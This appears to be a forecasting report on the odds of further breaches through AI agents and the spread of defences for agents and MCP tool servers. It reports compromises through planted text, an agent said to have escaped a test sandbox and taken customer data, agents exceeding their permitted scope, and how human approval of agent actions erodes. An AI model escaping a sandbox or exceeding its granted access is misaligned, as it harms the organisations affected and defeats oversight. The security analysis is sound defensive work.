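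The 2026 figures mostly show that exploitation starts quickly, though each company measures the time between different start and end points. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports an average of under three days for serious flaws in the third quarter, based on data from the security company Rapid7. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, also uses Rapid7 data and reports that 71 percent of exploitation began within a week of disclosure. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) found that attackers targeted 36 percent of 332 exploited flaws within a day of publication and another 27 percent within the week. Sysdig saw the first attempt on LMDeploy 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub's notice, which would not be unusual in CrowdSec's data.

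VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives more mixed evidence on whether exploitation is speeding up. The median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by publication day fell from 28.93 to 23.43 percent.

These statistics cover only exploited flaws, which are rare. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that, in Google's data, 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or one in 431, had been exploited. If 71 percent of the exploited flaws were attacked within a week of disclosure, a newly disclosed flaw has about a 0.16 percent chance of being attacked in its first week, not 71 percent.

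Shorter lags also add fewer victims than one might expect from the numbers. xm4ch1ne reports that companies take 48 to 76 days to repair serious web flaws. An attacker who arrives on day five finds most companies still vulnerable, so arriving a week before the fix is released catches only a few more. The largest increase in victims came when the lag fell below the repair time, years ago.

The number of exploited flaws is a better guide to how much the attack rate has changed. Google recorded 127 in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, so the monthly average rose about 1.7-fold, from 10.6 to 17.6. Google attributes most of the growth to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already had fixes, possibly using AI to analyse them. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) earlier found no upward trend in the number of flaws exploited before they had a fix, which was 100 in 2023,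 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, though the monthly average has risen from eight to 11 in 2026.

A multiplier of 1.2 seems reasonable for the forecast. The forecast should not use the full rise of 1.7 times. That rise concerns software flaws, whereas the one confirmed compromise began with planted text, and part of it falls within the 24 months already counted.

### Four times as many known flaws

Datadog found that the median cloud workload had four serious vulnerabilities in February 2026 and 16 in November. Most of the increase came after May, when AI models good at finding flaws became available. The measurement covers third-party libraries in customers' applications, so it reflects the software around an agent more than the agent itself.

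Published flaws rose fourfold in nine months, but most of them probably already existed in February and nobody had found them. Publication helps attackers by showing them where to look, but the number of exploited flaws has risen far less than fourfold. Extra flaws mostly make it easier for an intruder who already controls an agent to reach other systems. They don't help the intruder fool the agent, so the multiplier for this trend is only 1.1.

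### More agents to attack

Published forecasts of agent growth vary widely. The research firm Gartner (2025) forecast that 40 percent of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5 percent. In April, Gartner (2026) forecast that the average Fortune 500 company would have over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That is at least a ten-thousandfold increase in three years, or more than twentyfold a year.

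Putting a multiplier like that into the formula would make another breach within months almost certain. But these are forecasts, and 10,000 copies of one agent inside a company do not give an outsider 10,000 independent ways in. The milestones count organisations, so the number of organisations with exposed agents matters more than the number of agents. The closest measured figures are Datadog's for the share of organisations using cloud-hosted AI services, which rose between September 2025 and September 2026 from 17 to 23 percent on Google Cloud, from 13 to 21 percent on Amazon's cloud and from 11 to 16 percent on Microsoft's, or by about half overall.

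Monthly downloads of MCP's development kits rose fourfold, which suggests that organisations already using AI were also giving it more tools. Assuming that exposure doubles each year is a compromise between the two measures. The midpoint of the 24-month record is December 2025, about 18 months before June 2027, the midpoint of a forecast to the end of 2027. Doubling each year over those 18 months multiplies exposure by nearly 3.

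However, newer models resist known injections several times better than their predecessors, and makers of hosted agents can add protections for all their users at once. Attackers adapt, and many companies build their own agents, so the gain in practice is likely to be much smaller than in tests with a fixed set of attacks. Halving the rate seems about right, which makes the overall multiplier 1.2 × 1.1 × 3 × 0.5, or about 2.

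These are judgements, and the last two could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The table gives the chance of another confirmed compromise, starting from Cline alone.

| Multiplier | By the end of 2027 (13 months) | By the end of 2028 (25 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no trend) | 48% | 66% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 82% | 91% |

The growth in exposure would justify a higher multiplier through the end of 2028, but models should have improved further by then, so 2 still seems a fair central value.

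### Reaching ten victims

The formula gives a poor estimate of the chance that ten organisations will be compromised within the next twelve months if it treats each victim as an independent draw. Even with the rate doubled, it puts that chance at only 0.3 percent. But victims come in clusters. In the SSRF record, the tenth victim followed the first almost at once because one person scanned for all of them.

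It makes more sense to forecast campaigns and then estimate what share of them reach ten organisations. Two of the five SSRF episodes did, Thompson's and the Exchange attacks. Confirming the victims is harder, since Thompson's other victims became public only through a prosecution and the Exchange total was an estimate. If half of the campaigns that large had their victims confirmed in time, one campaign in five would count.

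That lowers the rate of qualifying events to a fifth, so the multiplier of 2 becomes 0.4. The formula then gives 25 percent by the end of 2027 and 41 percent by the end of 2028. The one-in-five fraction may be too high, because it is based on five episodes chosen for being well known, and such episodes are more likely to have had many victims. But the fraction could be higher for agents, because one mailing of planted text can reach thousands of companies, many of which run the same model.

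### What other forecasters expect

In the most quoted forecast, Gartner predicted in December 2024 that by 2028 a quarter of enterprise breaches would trace back to the abuse of AI agents by outsiders or malicious insiders, according to Intelligent CXO's *a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI* (2024). In June, Gartner (2026) repeated the figure, but said the breaches would come through "agent-based attack surfaces" because of poor machine identities and a lack of context-aware policies.

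The two versions could resolve differently. If a criminal used an agent to break into a company that had no AI of its own, the breach might count as agent abuse under the 2024 wording, but probably not under the 2026 wording. Such attacks are common enough to matter, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes recent intrusions that attackers automated with agent frameworks. Resolving either version would require a census of breaches with an agreed cause for each, and Gartner does not name such a census.

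The forecast of a quarter by 2028 looks too high if it counts only breaches in which an agent was the way in. Kutscher reports that software exploits accounted for 32 percent of intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, voice phishing for 11 percent and email phishing for 6 percent, and that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Agents would have to go from one confirmed case to more than twice the share that voice phishing had. The forecast is more plausible if it counts any breach involving AI, since Townsend reports that AI appeared in 8 percent of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026, and that share would only have to triple.

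Even if Gartner is right only in the narrow sense, the ten-organisation milestone will be reached well before the end of 2028. The 41 percent estimate above therefore conflicts with Gartner's forecast. The estimate is based on how few cases have surfaced in two years, while Gartner may be giving more weight to how quickly companies are installing agents.

Gartner's other forecasts are further from the event in question. In March Gartner (2026) predicted that half of companies' incident response effort would go to incidents involving custom-built AI applications by 2028. Checking this would require a survey of security teams' hours, and the total would include failures with no attacker. In April Gartner (2026) expected a quarter of enterprise generative AI applications to have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9 percent in 2025. This forecast has a baseline, but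 a judge would have to decide what counts as minor. Gartner (2025) predicted that agents would halve the time needed to exploit exposed accounts by 2027. That forecast concerns attackers' own agents, and its date has not passed.

The credit bureau Experian made a bolder prediction, that in 2026 agents "may overtake human error as the leading cause of data breaches" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The word "may" makes this prediction impossible to disprove.

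Forrester's *Predictions 2026* is the most useful of these forecasts because it can soon be checked. It predicted that an agentic AI deployment would cause a public breach in 2026 and lead to employees being fired. Knowles (2025) reported the prediction in October 2025, in *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026*, so it was made before the year began.

Less than four weeks remain, and whether Forrester's forecast has come true depends on how it is read. The Cline incident comes closest because Cline's own agent let the attacker in. But Cline lost control of a release channel, with no known loss of user data, and Forrester may not have meant that by a breach. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and accessed personal data, which sounds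 more like an attacker's agent than one a company deployed. The dismissals are even harder to check, because companies rarely announce why someone left. A strict judge would probably leave the forecast unresolved or call it wrong, though a lenient one could call the breach half right.

Academic models of cyber risk avoid this vagueness by forecasting quantities that people already count. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) modelled a decade of reported data breaches and found that neither their size nor their frequency had grown. Headlines had suggested growth because a few breaches are vastly larger than the rest. The number of breaches per day followed a negative binomial distribution, which the event-rate formula above also implies for future counts. This result is a reason not to infer a trend from one dramatic year, though it predates agents by several years.

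The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, run by the incident response organisation FIRST, estimates each day the probability that each catalogued software flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. It could help with published flaws in tool servers. It would not help with attacks through planted text, because a company's home-made agent usually has no catalogue entry. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus could cover those attacks. They ask many people for a probability on the same question and first require rules for how it will be resolved, which the commercial forecasts lack.

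### Dated probabilities

The estimates below start from the formula with a multiplier of 2 and depart from it where there is a reason to.

| Event | Formula, end of 2027 | Estimate, end of 2027 | Formula, end of 2028 | Estimate, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent-mediated compromise with confirmed material harm | 67% | 75% | 82% | 90% |
| First confirmed breach through a flaw in a tool server | 31% | 45% | 43% | 65% |
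| Ten organisations with such breaches within twelve months | 25% | 25% | 41% | 40% |
| A breach exposing data on at least 100 million people | 31% | 10% | 43% | 20% |

The first two estimates are higher than the formula's result because the confirmed count is a minimum. According to Markovic, Google's September report describes attackers exploiting agent-building frameworks such as Flowise and Langflow, in some cases through prompt injection, but names no victims. For tool servers, the formula starts from zero events, although attackers were already taking over nginx-ui servers in April. The count is zero only because no company has admitted a loss.

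The number of known flaws supports the same conclusion. Researchers disclosed over 1,500 vulnerabilities in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, about half of them in agent frameworks. At the general rate of one in 431, attackers would exploit three or four of them. Some of those exploits would not involve a tool server, and some would have no victims who report being harmed.

The estimate in the last row is far below the formula's result because there is no event of that size to count, so the result comes entirely from the added half. The SSRF record is a better guide. It contains one breach on that scale in the 148 months since Riancho's talk, and applying the formula to that count gives 12 percent by the end of 2027 and 21 percent by the end of 2028. These figures are probably a little high, since SSRF became a natural comparison partly because it produced such a breach.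 But agents may come to have far wider access than a firewall ever did, which would raise the probability.

### Scoring the forecast later

The usual way to judge probabilities like these is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)<sup>2</sup> over all the forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25.

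Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 75 percent chance, saying 100 percent gives an expected score of 0.25, because one time in four they would take the full penalty of 1. Saying 75 percent gives 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625, or about 0.19.

Suppose that by the end of 2027 there has been another confirmed compromise and a breach through a tool server, but neither of the larger events. The four estimates for that date would score 0.11, where lower is better. The plain formula without a trend gives 48, 19, 14 and 19 percent, and would score 0.25. If none of the four events happens, the estimates would score 0.21 and the plain formula 0.08. Comparing the two scores directly tests whether the adjustments for trends and undercounting helped.

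Four forecasts are too few to judge a forecaster's skill. Even if all four probabilities were exactly right, the expected score would be about 0.18. One large campaign could also trigger several of the events together. New estimates every six months, under the same rules, would provide a more useful record.

The judge should also wait before deciding. WorkOS, a company that makes tools for developers, disclosed on November 2, 2026 that someone had accessed an internal sales tool and retrieved customer records. Four days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), WorkOS attributed the access to a security researcher's agent, which the researcher said had escaped from a test environment. Anyone who classified the case on the first day would have misclassified it. Judging the 2027 forecasts at the end of June 2028 would leave time for most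 such corrections, though not for a case like Thompson's, in which the full list of victims took years to emerge.

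## Estimating how fast defences for agents will spread

No single defence protects agents the way the session token protects a cloud machine's credentials. Five defences each cover part of the risk, so a company that adopts just one remains open to attacks that only another would stop.

| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication on tool servers | Strangers who call the tools directly | Planted text, because the agent is a permitted caller |
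| Limits on where an agent and its tools may connect | Requests to internal addresses, and data sent to unknown ones | Misuse of destinations the agent needs |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Later or wider use of a stolen credential | Anything the credential allows while it lasts |
| Isolated execution | Code that tries to reach the rest of the machine or network | Misuse of tools connected to the isolated environment |
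| Human approval of risky actions | Actions that a reviewer recognises as wrong | Actions that look routine |

A login check would have kept strangers out of the nginx-ui servers. At the insurance company, an outbound limit could have blocked the message that carried the claims report to an outsider. At Cline, the thief apparently held the publishing token for at least eight days, so a token that lasted an hour or less would have expired before the release.

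### What the MCP specification requires

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one machine, and its original specification of November 2024 required no authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the specification then changed. In March 2025 the maintainers adopted OAuth 2.1 as the framework for servers that agents reach over the web. In June 2025 they required each server to check that the tokens it received had been issued for it, and in November 2025 they changed the preferred way for client software to register.

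Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), whose current revision dates from July 28, 2026, still makes authorization optional. A server that does use it must reject expired tokens and tokens meant for another service, and must never pass a caller's token on. These rules target the confused deputy problem by stopping a server from using authority granted for a different purpose. A server running on the user's own machine should not use the scheme and should instead take its credentials from the local environment, which can easily mean a long-lived key.

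Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists some smaller changes that tighten security, such as a rule that client software must never reuse credentials from one login service with another. It also lists a new minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

Syed's June 2026 draft for the IETF describes the specification as having no normative (binding) security requirements. This is literally wrong, because the authorization text contains many binding rules, but it is right about the effect, because a server that never checks who is calling still complies. The draft, which expired on December 3 without becoming binding, would have required servers to check where a web address actually leads when they connect to it, and to restrict file tools to the folders they need. It would also have required servers to refuse tool calls until an opening handshake was complete,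 but the July revision of the specification removed the handshake about eight weeks after the draft.

### How many tool servers turn strangers away

Early scans found almost no protection. *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg, 2025) reported that the security company Knostic had found 1,862 tool servers on the internet and checked 119 by hand, all of which listed their tools to anyone who asked. In December, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a scan by the risk-management company Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 tool servers without any authorization.

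The 2026 studies are larger and more encouraging. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live servers through search engines that index internet-connected machines. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, from the cloud security company Wiz, covers servers that organisations have left reachable. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 entries at random from the official MCP registry and contacted each without credentials on October 24 and again on November 24.

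| Study | What a stranger tried | Share that did not allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, 2025 | Listing the tools | 0% of 119 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | Reaching the tools | 59% of 7,973 |
| Padilla, July 2026 | Using the tools | 77% of 464 |
| Wiz, undated | Listing the tools | About 30% |
| Wiz, undated | Getting real data from a tool | About 58% |
| Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | Opening a connection | 29% of 1,000 |
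| Wang and colleagues, November 2026 | Opening a connection | 27.5% of 1,000 |

These figures disagree less than they seem to, because a server can let anyone connect and list its tools while refusing to run them. The most important question is whether a stranger can use the tools, and the three 2026 studies put the share of servers that prevent this between 58 and 77 percent, although some of the failures Padilla and Wiz counted as protection may have come from broken tools. By that loose standard, tool servers reached 50 percent enforcement about a year after the March 2025 revision, whereas IMDSv2 took nearly six years.

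The comparison flatters tool servers. Many of them started life with a password, so nobody had to retrofit anything. The protection is also uneven: in Zhou and colleagues' sample 30 percent of servers used OAuth, and 29 percent relied on a fixed key or token that may never expire. Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. (They had to leave out 316 servers behind strict corporate access controls, so the best-protected servers were probably missing from the test.)

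The open servers are less alarming than their number makes them seem, because most of those Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one was a customer-records system, meant for internal use, that gave anyone access to more than 5,000 entries with names, phone numbers and addresses. Wiz found a sensitive system behind about 10 percent of exposed servers.

Wiz's claim that age partly explains the gap looks doubtful. Nearly all the servers Wiz found negotiated the original 2024 version of the protocol, which has no authentication. But *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that 89 percent of 12,520 servers gave the March 2025 version. When Wang and colleagues requested an even later version, only 17 of 523 servers answered with the original. A server normally agrees to the version its caller requests if it can, so each scan may mostly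 have recorded the version it asked for. If so, the software on most open servers is recent enough to support a login, but the owners have not switched one on, as with most of Amazon's machines in 2022.

Owners also rarely add a credential requirement to a server that is already running. Of the 626 registry endpoints that answered Wang and colleagues without credentials in October, eight required them a month later, though three of those eight had moved to a new address. Six other endpoints stopped requiring credentials. One month is a short period, but with a net change this close to zero, protection has to spread mainly through new servers replacing old ones.

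### Defences that scanners can't see

Outside scans can't reach the agents that companies build for their own staff, so the evidence about those agents comes from published code, questionnaires and data from Datadog's customers.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect a model to tool servers. About 91 percent keep logs, and 77 percent let the user turn servers or tools off. Only 37 percent wait for a person's approval before running a tool, and in the rest the model can run any tool that is switched on.

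*69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026) reports that 32 percent of surveyed companies give each agent its own narrow identity and 30 percent isolate high-risk agents. Isolation falls to 20 percent at companies with at least 1,000 employees, the same pattern Datadog saw with large customers and IMDSv2. In a survey reported by Security Point Break (2026), 43 percent ran agents on shared or generic accounts. These figures are rough, because only 21 percent of organisations in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, kept a live inventory of their agents. Managers without an inventory have to guess how many of their agents are isolated.

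Datadog's 2026 figures on data perimeters are the best available guide to how companies adopt limits of this kind, because they are based on settings instead of opinions. A data perimeter ties credentials to a company's own accounts or network, and the share of organisations with one rose from 40 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2026. That is quick, but the test is lenient. An organisation passes if just one of its access policies contains one of the listed conditions, such as a restriction on the caller's address, so a rule on a single storage folder is enough.

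Few organisations go beyond rules on individual storage folders, which 47 percent have. Only 2.3 percent use company-wide policies that limit what every account may do, and 0.4 percent use those that limit who may reach any of the company's resources. Yet 96 percent already use the Amazon feature that both kinds of policy depend on, which groups accounts under one organisation. Datadog could count a company as having a perimeter even if the folder its agent reads is unprotected.

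Short-lived credentials are spreading more steadily. Among organisations that release software to Amazon's cloud through GitHub's automation service, the share using only short-lived credentials rose from 37 percent in 2024 to 45 percent in 2025 and 54 percent in 2026. The share is 22 percent on Google Cloud and 5 percent on Microsoft's cloud. However, 30 percent of user accounts on Amazon's cloud had access keys more than three years old in 2026, up from 20 percent in 2023.

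### A model of replacement

If owners rarely change what is already running, the protected share depends on two things: how fast they replace deployments and how many of the replacements come protected. Let S be the share protected now, r the share of deployments replaced each year and p the share of new deployments that are protected. Then

S(next year) = S + r(p − S)

Suppose 10 percent of deployments are protected, owners replace half of all deployments each year, and 90 percent of new ones are protected. Out of 100 deployments, the 50 that owners keep include 5 protected ones, and the 50 new ones include 45. That makes 50 protected deployments, which matches the formula's result, 10 + 0.5 × (90 − 10) = 50.

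| Replaced each year (r) | New ones protected (p) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 15% | 90% | 22% | 32% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 45% |

The gap between S and p shrinks by the same fraction, r, every year, so after n years S = p − (p − S₀)(1 − r)<sup>n</sup>, where S₀ is the starting share. The replacement rate therefore determines how fast S approaches p. If p is 90 percent, S approaches 90 percent but never reaches it, so near-complete enforcement requires either a higher p or fixing old deployments.

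If the number of deployments grows by a fraction g each year and the additions are protected at the same rate as the replacements, r in the formula becomes (r + g)/(1 + g). For tool servers, g is very large. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026, and Wang and colleagues' October snapshot held 49,562 records. The two studies may not have counted entries in exactly the same way, but their figures suggest that the registry doubled in about two months. More than half of Wang and colleagues' entries had first appeared since late August, which is consistent with that growth.

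Because of this growth, the protected share of servers rises faster than the number of unprotected servers falls. Suppose 10 of 100 servers are protected, 15 percent are replaced each year, and 90 percent of new servers, including replacements, are protected. If the total doubles within the year, the protected share rises from 10 to 56 percent, but the number of unprotected servers falls only from 90 to 88. Someone scanning for unprotected servers has nearly as many to find.

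### Estimating r and p

Wang and colleagues' two visits give a rough value of r for tool servers. Of 422 endpoints that showed only the old protocol in October and still answered in November, 27 (6.4 percent) appeared to have added the new one. Sixteen of the 27 belonged to a single operator, and excluding it lowers the rate to 2.7 percent. If these monthly rates held for a year, 55 percent of endpoints would add the new protocol, or 28 percent with that operator excluded.

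Servers also disappear. Of the 913 endpoints that responded in October, 38 were unreachable a month later, leaving out one host whose 47 entries all failed together. At that rate, about 40 percent would disappear in a year, though a few would come back. An r between 0.3 and 0.5 therefore seems reasonable for listed tool servers. The dangerous ones may disappear more slowly, as Padilla's most severely flawed servers did.

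An upgrade protects nobody if the new version still lets anyone connect, and running old and new versions together creates a problem that Amazon's customers would recognise. In October, 37 endpoints required credentials on the new interface but accepted connections from anyone on the old one. Wang and colleagues did not try to run tools on these endpoints, so the old interface may have refused requests after the connection. But the MCP maintainers have set no date for retiring the old versions, and owners must secure both interfaces for as long as they run both.

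The clearest evidence for p comes from an insecure default. Microsoft creates its cloud AI services with long-lived keys already generated, and Datadog found that 97 percent of organisations leave them in place. On Amazon's equivalent service, where such keys are not the standard route, 17 percent of organisations use them. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because an organisation can leave a key in place without using it. Still, they suggest that customers accept nearly any default that works, and that a secure default could push p above 90 percent.

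### Three paths

When customers must opt in, p stays low and old deployments change only when an owner updates them. This happened with IMDSv2 in its early years.

When new deployments come protected, p is high and r decides how long the rest takes.

When a provider switches everyone at once, r is effectively 1. Wang and colleagues give a small example, in which a single operator accounted for most of the upgrades observed that month. They also cite research on QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic, which found that large operators changed their settings almost simultaneously while people who managed their own servers took years.

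Providers can spread defences to hosted agents by changing default settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on August 7 that auto mode, which automatically checks risky actions, would become the default for individual and small-team customers. In late October the company extended the default to new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. Business customers are further behind. According to the software vendor Hyrax, administrators will get an email before their default changes, and customers who use the API or another company's cloud still have to opt in. Other providers would also have to change their own defaults.

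The spread of defences is harder to estimate for tool servers that companies run themselves. Some registries and hosting platforms already put a login in front of every server, and *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) found that such platform-level controls secured most of 179 remote endpoints. Padilla notes, however, that general-purpose hosting services give each new server a public address and require no authentication. Censys found that eight networks, most of them belonging to large cloud companies, carry about 41 percent of exposed tool servers, but a cloud company that rents out machines can't easily tell which programs should require a login.

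The estimate below puts these servers on the default path from the middle of 2027. It assumes that the official development kits or the main hosting services will start requiring a login unless the owner opts out. Nobody has announced such a change, but developers do rely on shared software that could include it, since 81 percent of the applications in Majeed and colleagues' study use an official kit.

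In-house agents are on the opt-in path, because no outside provider can narrow their permissions without knowing what work they do. If isolating agents and giving them their own identities were unrelated choices, about 10 percent of companies would do both, based on the survey figures (0.32 × 0.30). Careful companies probably tend to do both, so 15 percent is a better starting estimate.

Two opt-in defences with measured adoption suggest how fast adoption of agent defences might grow from 15 percent. Exclusive use of short-lived pipeline logins rose from 37 to 54 percent in two years, which doubled the odds of adoption (the share using a defence divided by the share not using it). The odds of enforcing IMDSv2 grew about 2.3-fold a year, helped by Amazon's changes to its defaults. From 15 percent, the odds must grow 5.7-fold for adoption to reach 50 percent and 51-fold for it to reach 90 percent.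 At the slower pace, adoption would reach 50 percent in about 5 years and 90 percent in about 11. At the faster pace, it would take a little over 2 years and nearly 5 years.

| Deployment | Defence counted | Path | Half protected | 90 percent protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agents | Automatic check on risky actions | Provider switches everyone | During 2027 | 2028 to 2030 |
| Self-run tool servers | Refusing tool calls from strangers | Secure default from mid-2027 | Reached by mid-2026 | 2030 to 2032 |
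| In-house agents | Isolation and a narrow identity of their own | Customers opt in | Late 2028 to mid-2031 | 2031 to 2037, perhaps never |

The dates for hosted agents are a judgement about how soon providers will move their business customers, because there is no curve to fit yet. The dates for tool servers come from the replacement formula, starting at 60 percent, with p at 95 percent and r between 0.3 and 0.5. If the default never changes, p would presumably stay near 60 percent, and these servers would never reach 90 percent. Intentionally public servers, such as those that answer questions about a product's manual, should not count against the total, though they will often be hard to identify with a scanner.

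The in-house range is probably too early, because isolation and narrow permissions make an agent less useful, a drawback that short-lived logins and IMDSv2 did not have.

### Settings that owners loosen

Counting enabled settings may also overstate protection because an agent's user can click through a warning or widen a permission whenever either gets in the way. A machine that enforces IMDSv2, by contrast, rejects all IMDSv1 requests.

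Human approval weakens as people use agents more. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that, in an Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and by their 750th session the share was over 40 percent. Hyrax, citing Anthropic's data, reports that people who keep the prompts on approve 97 percent of them. In a test described in the same post, human reviewers caught a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) argues against reviewing every command because review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

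If 37 percent of applications ask for approval, users leave it on in 60 percent of sessions, and reviewers catch 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, then approval stops about 3 percent of dangerous actions, the product of the three rates. This is only a rough order of magnitude because the three figures describe different products and people.

But loosening approval does not always make users less safe. In the same test, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the commands, and it did not become less effective as sessions went on. Anthropic ran this test on its own product, and a determined attacker would probably get more commands past the check. Even so, a user who replaces approval prompts with such a check is probably safer, although the change would appear as a decline in a survey question about human oversight.

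Some settings don't work as labelled. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested each option in the menus of commercial agents. Claude created a draft email without asking, despite a setting that required it to ask every time. Claude Cowork warned that permission to delete files would end with the task, but the task still had that permission if the user reopened it later. Approvals can also become outdated. Kraishan found that 51 percent of tool servers with more than one version had changed what they advertise, and that 4 percent had moved to a different host under the same registry name, so a company may be using something different from what it vetted.

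The objection therefore applies with different force to each defence. It barely affects outbound limits and logins, which an administrator sets once and which no employee can click away. For human approval it is close to decisive. Isolation and narrow identities lie in between, because owners add permissions as they give an agent more work, and 53 percent of organisations in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reported agents exceeding their scope. (Zenity, which sells agent security, paid for that survey.)

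A forecaster can allow for this by raising the adoption threshold. If a third of nominally protected in-house agents run with loosened settings, 75 percent must be nominally protected before half actually are. Starting from 15 percent, the same two growth rates reach 75 percent between late 2029 and 2034.
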